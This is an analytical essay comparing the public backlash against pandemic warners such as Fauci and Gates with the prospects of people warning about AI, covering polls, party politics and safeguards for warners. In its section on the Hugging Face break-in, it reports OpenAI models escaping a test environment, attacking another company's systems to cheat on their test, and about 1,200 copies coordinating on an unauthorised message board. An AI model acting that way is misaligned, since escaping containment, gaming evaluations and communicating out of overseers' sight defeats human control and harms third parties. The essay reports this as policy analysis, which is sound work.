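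Fauci and Osterholm gave much the same early advice on masks, but only Fauci faced a heavy backlash for it. Osterholm also made a much worse forecast in 2021 and faced little backlash for it. If error were the main cause, he should have faced more. Fauci's office and his public disagreement with Trump set him apart from the others who gave this advice.

The difference between Fauci and Birx is the best evidence that party cues explain the backlash. But clashing with a party leader did little harm to someone few of the leader's supporters had heard of. Garrett was ruder about Trump than Fauci was, but no congressional committee took an interest in her.

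The backlash against Daszak best supports the error explanation, because investigators had documentary evidence against him and both parties condemned him. Error explains the reaction to Fauci less well, because Democrats came to trust him more in the same months that Republicans lost trust in him, although both could see the same mistakes.

Visible responsibility for the restrictions therefore seems to best predict who was attacked, while party best predicts who attacked them. Errors mattered most for whether distrust spread to people who had no political reason for it. They also gave hostile politicians real mistakes to cite, which made their accusations harder to dismiss.

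Gates is the main exception. His wealth, fame and long association with vaccines explain the backlash against him better than party, responsibility for the restrictions or error does.

### The limits of seven famous cases

Seven cases are too few to separate this many causes. Fauci held office, clashed with a president and made real mistakes, so nobody can say how he would have fared with only one of these against him. The table also has no warner who held high office during the pandemic, made no notable mistakes and stayed out of politics, which would be the most useful case to have. Several entries are also matters of judgement, and someone who thinks Fauci lied about masks would fill in his row differently.

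A more serious problem is that these people are in the table because they are famous, and some of them are famous because they were attacked. This can make power appear to protect people from a backlash even when it makes one more likely. Suppose that 100 people warned of a pandemic, and that five of the ten who held power faced a backlash, as did nine of the other 90. Power then made a backlash five times as likely. But if we only hear about warners who held power or were attacked, we see ten powerful warners, half of whom were attacked, and nine others, all of whom were attacked.

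The same selection makes a backlash look more common than it was. At the same Georgetown forum as Fauci in 2017, Bill Steiger warned of an unexpected crisis, and hardly anyone has mentioned his warning since.

A fairer test would begin with a list made before the pandemic. A good one would be the membership of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which published the last big official warning in September 2019. Its members included Fauci and George Gao, who later took part in Event 201. Its co-chair was Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of WHO, and most people who came to hate Fauci have probably never heard of her.

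## Whether people who warn about AI face the same reversal

On 26 August 2026 Bill Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words about the dangers of AI. He had already warned of a pandemic, and he now became one of the best-known AI warners, people who say publicly that advanced AI could cause very large harm and that society is unready. People who called him a plotter in 2020 can now hold a second prediction against him.

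No disaster on the scale of COVID-19 has vindicated the people who warn about AI, so it is too early to see a full reversal. But serious AI incidents occurred in 2026, and several people who warn about AI already have powerful opponents. Hardly anyone who warned of a pandemic had such opponents before 2020.

### Gates's second warning

ABC News' *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026) quotes Gates as writing, "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era." He had made nearly the same complaint about epidemics in 2015. He named three main risks: many jobs will disappear for good, criminals and terrorists will be able to do more harm, and AI companions could stunt children's social development. An abridged version of his text, republished as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, adds that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways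 their designers didn't intend".

Gates wants new national bodies to direct AI policy, and an international organisation partly modelled on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties protecting the ozone layer. He would also reserve some jobs for people, and tax robots and AI tokens (the units in which AI companies measure use). In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), published as long extracts in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*, Gates admits that he does not know who should choose the reserved jobs or how to stop companies from cheating.

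He was blunter in interviews. He told GeekWire that people in AI had long said the industry would stop and think at certain dangerous points, such as making bioweapons easier to build or losing control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. *The most dangerous thing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called leaving the industry to regulate itself "insane".

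In September, Bill Gates told NBC that AI is powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths" (Scribner, 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*). This is a claim about what AI could do, with no date or probability. He came closer to a forecast when he told Axios that on the current course there is "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*). But he did not say how to measure the outcome, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong.

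On 4 December Gates sent the incoming Congress an open letter with seven steps for its first 100 days. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) calls the letter a rare appeal from him for specific American laws. Gates wants companies to give the government their safety evaluations before releasing their most advanced models, and regulators to have the power to enforce restrictions. The letter also covers tax law, age checks for AI companions and, according to *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026), an AI-based early warning system for cyber and biological threats.

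Gates argues that only the federal government can act on the necessary scale, citing the New Deal, the G.I. Bill and the trillions of dollars Washington mobilised during COVID-19 (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). The last example is accurate but a poor choice for persuading Republicans who came to resent the pandemic response.

Neither the abridged essay nor the *Il Foglio* extracts mention the 2015 talk. Gates had used it in his annual letter that January, which Fortune (2026) quotes. He recalled warning that the world was not ready for a pandemic, and said that "an even greater risk" now was that a non-government group would use open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon. The talk is his best credential as a warner but also his accusers' favourite piece of evidence, so both mentioning it and leaving it out have drawbacks for him.

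According to CTV News, Gates acknowledged in the essay that he still has deep ties to the technology industry and said that his investment profits will go to his foundation, which plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over two decades. Peter Daszak did not disclose his financial interests to readers of the *Lancet* letter in February 2020. But people who object to the foundation's influence still have reason to object, since Gates's profits will add to that influence.

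### How people received the essay

Most news organisations treated the essay as seriously as they had Gates's warning in 2015. Others were also warning about AI. In the week of his letter to Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency, and Randi Weingarten, who leads one of the two big American teachers' unions, demanded an immediate pause in developing the most dangerous systems. Both are on the left and want to go further than Gates does.

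Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI governance, criticized Gates's argument in *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (2026). She agrees with him about crime, cybersecurity and children, but points out that most countries have already begun to plan for AI and says that pretending otherwise makes their work less effective. She would tax the people who make money from AI rather than the robots, which she calls "uncountable". She also suspects that some of his argument helps prop up the value of AI companies.

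The conservative site PJ Media had recommended Michael Osterholm's interview with Joe Rogan in March 2020, but it was hostile to Gates's essay. In *Bill Gates Has a Plan to Save His Reputation*, Pinsker (2026) presents the essay as an attempt to recover from scandal, and says that it will please China and that Gates had bought his earlier popularity with donations. The first accusation was easy to make because Gates published the essay two months after Congress questioned him about Jeffrey Epstein. Even if he wanted to repair his reputation, he could still be right about AI. RedState, another conservative site, ran the headline *Bill Gates Peddles New Extreme Billion-Death AI Claim* (Clark, 2026).

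The *Washington Examiner*'s coverage was harder to classify. Its news report, *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*, was neutral. Four days after the essay, it ran an opinion article, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), whose writer thought that news about AI was starting to resemble "a previous science-driven, pandemic-causing tech disaster". The writer treated the lab-leak hypothesis as established, which it is not. Still, the comparison shows that distrust left over from the pandemic can also make conservatives want more caution about AI. This kind of distrust threatens people who build AI much more than people who only warn about it.

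None of these critics accused Gates of planning an AI disaster, though a few articles are a poor sample of conservative opinion. The older suspicion of him also persists. In 2025 PolitiFact corrected a post claiming that Gates had linked the closure of the US foreign aid agency to a "mystery illness" and the next pandemic. He had actually said that closing the agency could cause millions of deaths.

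### Two warners in one book

Others had connected the two subjects before Gates did. In 2017 Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy published *Warnings*, a book about experts whose correct predictions of disaster went unheeded. The second half profiles people whose predictions had not yet come true, including Laurie Garrett on pandemics and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI.

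Clarke and Eddy wanted to help governments recognise a good warning, so they examined the warning, the warner, the critics and the officials who had to respond. They focused on warners whom people ignore and wrote much less about what happens to a warner after the disaster, when the public is looking for someone to blame.

Garrett's warning came true less than three years later, and she gained an audience but no power over policy. Yudkowsky's position is similar. He runs no AI company and holds no office, and he became better known in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares. But he has proposed much harsher measures than Garrett did. In *Time* magazine in 2023, he wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on advanced AI. His critics accused him of encouraging violence. He was describing how states might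 enforce a treaty, but people are likely to repeat such a drastic proposal without that context.

### Amodei and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is the most powerful person warning about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed a law that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, admit outside testers and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

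David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company or industry shapes rules for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December).

The charge rests on a reasonable argument. If an outside safety review cost $20 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a small competitor might go out of business. A government with the power to block risky training might also use it mostly on companies trying to catch up with Anthropic. But Amodei's law would apply only to the leading companies, which weakens the argument about small ones, and the waiting period would do the most harm to whichever company was ahead.

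Amodei also announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which no law required. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but the sacrifice is small.

Other people who warn about AI have attacked him from the opposite side. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They complained that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that in February it had dropped its commitments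 to pause unilaterally. On 19 November the company sold shares to the public in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever.

Pandemic warners rarely criticised one another like this. Osterholm defended WHO in 2010, and the scientists who signed the *Lancet* letter supported their colleagues in Wuhan. Open disagreement among AI warners makes it harder to believe that they are all part of one plot, but it probably harms Amodei more than Sacks's criticism does. Kreps and Kriner's experiments suggest that criticism does more damage when it comes from an unexpected source, and few people would expect AI safety researchers to attack Anthropic.

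A week after the statement, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, then publicly supported keeping humans in charge. According to *Newsweek*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that does a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

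This dispute resembles the use of Gates's 2010 remarks about vaccines and population growth, because in both cases people inferred from the words of someone who had given a warning that he wanted something most people would hate. The comparison is unfair to Axios in one respect, since it was reporting the views of real employees. Some people in AI think machines should eventually make important decisions, and the public is entitled to know whether these people work at the companies that build those machines.

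### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event in July 2026 came closest to testing how people treat AI warners after something they warned of happens. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had hacked out of a controlled test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

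METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 copies of the models had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

People who warned about AI had said for years that a system pursuing a narrow goal might break rules its makers took for granted, and this one did. A sceptic could reply that a company is also advertising its models when it tells the world how well they can hack. That objection is somewhat persuasive when a company describes its own laboratory tests, but much less so when the models have attacked another business.

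It is hard to tell whether the break-in raised the warners' standing. By September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Gates told GeekWire that he had once expected loss of control to be a problem for the distant future and was no longer sure, but he cited a safety researcher he had heard on a podcast. Pringle notes that Gates gave no specific example of AI's advances in his essay. Sacks still dismissed Amodei's plan four months after the break-in.

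Most of the blame went to OpenAI. California sued the company on 16 November and, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, argued that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A company that has publicly discussed such dangers will find it hard to argue that they were unforeseeable, which gives companies a reason to warn less.

### Opinion by party

Republicans and Democrats had similar levels of concern about AI in 2025. Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier years. In a Gallup survey that spring, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

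Politicians were divided in unusual ways too. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main spending bill. That October Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

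The parties differed more over who should regulate AI. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to do so effectively. Trump was president, so many people may have been judging him rather than the idea of regulation.

These figures should give people who warn about AI little reassurance. In April 2020 the gap between the parties' trust in Anthony Fauci was about as small, but by early September it had grown to 38 points. The 2025 surveys also predate the break-in and Trump's own policy for testing the most powerful models. His June 2026 order asks companies to submit these models to the government before release but does not require them to. When Gates says the arrangement "seems so empty to me", he is criticising Trump's policy, as he did in March 2020.

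Gates seems to be trying to avoid a repeat of the backlash. On the page *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he called the letter "a bipartisan AI agenda", and he told Fried that neither party was "very knowledgeable or being thoughtful about this". This even-handedness may not protect him. Trump runs the government, so Republicans are likely to hear any complaint about federal policy as a complaint about their party.

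### Threats and hidden backers

No one who warns about AI seems to have needed a safe house or round-the-clock guards because of a warning. The best-documented threat was against an AI company. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after a threat from a man previously linked to the protest group Stop AI. Many leaders of AI companies also warn about AI, but an attack on one of them would probably be motivated by anger at what they build rather than at their warnings.

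Opponents have used money and the law instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* interview, reports that Amodei has fallen out with the White House, the Pentagon and many people in the technology industry over his warnings. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety bill. One of the fund's main backers, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, has since helped write one of the AI safety proposals that Gates endorsed in December.

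People who warn about AI have also been suspected of having a hidden backer. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small campaign group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, was secretly behind its critics. The question had some basis, since Encode had supported part of Musk's case in court, but OpenAI also demanded Calvin's private messages about a California AI bill.

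Open Philanthropy's grants could give a conspiracy theorist more material. The organisation, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, paid for Event 201 and has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. *Politico* reported in 2023 that its money was also helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices. Open Philanthropy funded work on both pandemics and AI because it looked for disasters that could kill very large numbers of people and that few others were trying to prevent. But after an AI disaster, someone could use the same grants to argue that one organisation had rehearsed both the pandemic and the AI disaster.

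### The four explanations applied to AI

Foreseeing a disaster is more likely to bring blame on people who warn about AI than on people who warned of a pandemic. Gates could not have made the coronavirus, so his accusers had to invent a secret plan. Amodei and Altman openly make the kind of technology they warn about. If one of their systems caused a catastrophe, critics could say without any conspiracy theory that they had known the danger and gone ahead. Most people in the experiments on blame would probably agree, because those experiments were about people who caused a harm they could foresee.

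People who warn about AI have also published forecasts far more detailed than Gates's talk. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company month by month, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Like Event 201, it contains so many details that some will match almost any AI disaster.

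Gates's warning about AI could revive the suspicion he faced during COVID-19. In January 2026, he wrote that someone might use AI to design a biological weapon. If influenza pandemics continue at the past century's rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 33 percent. If one occurred, many people would remember that Gates had predicted another outbreak, and it might be hard to convince them that the virus was natural.

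Party cues are the hardest factor to predict. Trump's advisers have sided against Amodei, but some of Trump's best-known supporters fear AI, so Republican voters are getting conflicting cues, whereas the cues they got about Fauci were mostly consistent by the autumn of 2020.

The clearest difference is that no government has imposed an AI measure that burdens ordinary people as a lockdown does. Amodei's waiting period would delay models that nobody has used yet, which people are unlikely to miss. Even a ban on training new models could leave today's tools working. Gates's proposals would affect more people, since a tax on tokens would make AI services more expensive, but they would also protect some workers' jobs. If AI puts many people out of work, they are more likely to blame the companies that sell it than the people who wanted to slow it down.

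This could change quickly in an emergency. If an AI system shut down hospitals or banks, a government might switch off services that millions of people depend on. It would need expert advisers and would probably choose people who had warned of the danger, which would put them in the same position as Fauci during COVID-19.

Errors and concealment could hurt people who warn about AI at least as much as they hurt those who warned of a pandemic. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a senior researcher, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months because people might misuse it. When it released the model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and critics still cite this as a false alarm. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of computer code within three to six months. Most companies were nowhere near this by September, although AI now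 writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Like Osterholm's first forecast of COVID-19 deaths, the prediction was more accurate about scale than about timing.

The most damaging accusation of concealment comes from Gates, who told the *New York Times* that technology executives are "very worried" in private but urge each other to keep quiet because they are raising money. If this is true, they probably discussed it in emails that investigators would find after a disaster. David Morens's emails badly damaged the reputation of Fauci's institute, even though they did not show that anyone there had caused the pandemic. Emails showing that executives hid fears about their own product would be far more damaging.

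| AI warner | Power or stake | Main accusation so far | Closest pandemic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | A fortune, a foundation and ties to technology companies | Repairing his reputation, exaggerating the danger | Gates in 2020 |
| Amodei | Runs Anthropic | Regulatory capture, building what he warns about | Daszak, with much more money |
| Altman | Runs OpenAI | Inadequate safeguards | Daszak, with much more money |
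| Yudkowsky | None | Alarmism, encouraging violence | Garrett |

Daszak's case is most similar in motive, because he also raised money by describing the danger he worked with. But nobody has shown that his work released a virus, while the developer of the models that broke into Hugging Face is not in doubt.

### Whether to expect a reversal

The case for expecting a reversal starts with Fauci, who had the trust of both parties until the pandemic forced governments to make painful choices in 2020. Agreement about AI before a disaster is therefore weak evidence of what will happen after one. Among people who warn about AI, those with the most influence over AI policy also have the most to gain from it. They have wealthy enemies, some of whom work in the White House. A disaster would give them power or draw attention to the power they already had, and visible power was the best predictor of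 who faced a backlash in 2020.

However, the public already dislikes much of what the AI industry is doing, and a disaster would give people more reason to listen to its critics. During the pandemic, opponents of restrictions could say that the cure was worse than the disease, because most people who caught the virus recovered while everybody lived with the restrictions. It would be harder to say this about a law on training AI models. People also looked for someone to blame for the pandemic because a virus has no owner, whereas an AI system usually has an owner to blame. OpenAI, for example, admitted within weeks that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

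The second case is stronger for independent warners, while the first is stronger for people who run AI companies. Yudkowsky or a university researcher would probably fare about as well as Garrett did, with more fame and some abuse. Amodei and Altman should expect a severe backlash if their own products cause a disaster, and much of it would be deserved. It would then be misleading to say people had turned on them for being right. Gates is in between, because he does not run an AI company, but his wealth, his ties to Microsoft and the stories people already believe about him make him an easy target.

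This forecast depends on the kind of disaster. Mass unemployment would develop slowly, and people could argue for years about whether AI had caused it. A pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI would bring back lockdowns, vaccines and the dispute about laboratories all at once, and people who had warned about AI could then face a backlash much like the one in 2020.

### Safeguards that warners could adopt

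#### Probabilities and failure conditions

People who warn of a danger could attach a probability and a date to each forecast and say in advance what would prove it wrong. Few people who warned of a pandemic did this. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, tested the usual objection that people trust an expert less when the expert admits uncertainty. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC's news website, giving a numerical range made people trust the number and its source only slightly less. Vague verbal warnings about uncertainty reduced trust more.

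However, one probability is not enough to test a warner. Suppose a warner gives an AI disaster a 10 percent chance of happening by 2030 and a sceptic gives it 1 percent. If the disaster happens, the evidence favours the warner by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. So if there is no disaster, the warner should lose almost no credibility, and the public learns almost nothing about who judged the risk better.

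Forecasts of smaller events on the way to a catastrophe are more useful because they can test a warning before the catastrophe happens. If the warner gave each of five independent milestones an 80 percent chance, the sceptic gave each 30 percent, and four of them happened, the evidence would favour the warner by about 14 to 1. The industry's list of dangerous thresholds could have served as milestones, but companies did not define most of them precisely enough for outsiders to check.

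#### Disclosing interests

Disclosure has weaker support as a way to earn trust. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off.

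Disclosing an interest does not prevent accusations. Marc Van Ranst showed a slide listing his company ties and was accused anyway. But concealing an interest is worse, because it gives reasonable people grounds for suspicion, as Daszak's concealment did. People who warn about AI should disclose their interests because the public needs the information, but they should not expect to be better liked for it.

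#### Separating forecasts from policy

People sometimes reject a warning because they dislike the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had participants read a scientific forecast of global warming along with a policy to address it. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market. The policy made little difference among Democrats.

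Gates did the opposite of what this result supports. In his letter to Congress, he called for stronger defences against cyberattacks, but also asked it to consider tax changes that favour employing people and to identify work that should be reserved for humans. A reader who dislikes the economic proposals has a reason to doubt the danger of cyberattacks too. He would do better to publish the forecasts separately and say which he would still make if Congress rejected all his proposals.

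People who warn about AI can still take positions on policy. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), by John Kotcher and colleagues, tested statements attributed to a fictional climate scientist. Most kinds of advocacy did not reduce his credibility, though recommending more nuclear power plants did. The experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden found a far larger loss of trust among Trump's supporters. Supporting a candidate therefore seems much riskier for people who warn about AI than supporting a law.

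#### Messengers from several parties

This safeguard has the best evidence. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues studied 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse the COVID-19 vaccine said they were 7 percent more likely to get it than those who saw Democrats endorse it. The effect was modest, and the experiment measured intentions rather than vaccinations, but the effect came from one short message after a year of partisan conflict over the virus.

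People who warn about AI are in a better position than Fauci was, because prominent people in both parties already share their concern. They could agree now on a joint account of the main risks and on who would explain them to each party's supporters in an emergency. Fauci had no partner to explain the risks to Republicans once Trump turned on him. Deborah Birx, whom most Republicans still trusted in September 2020, might have persuaded some of them to listen to him.
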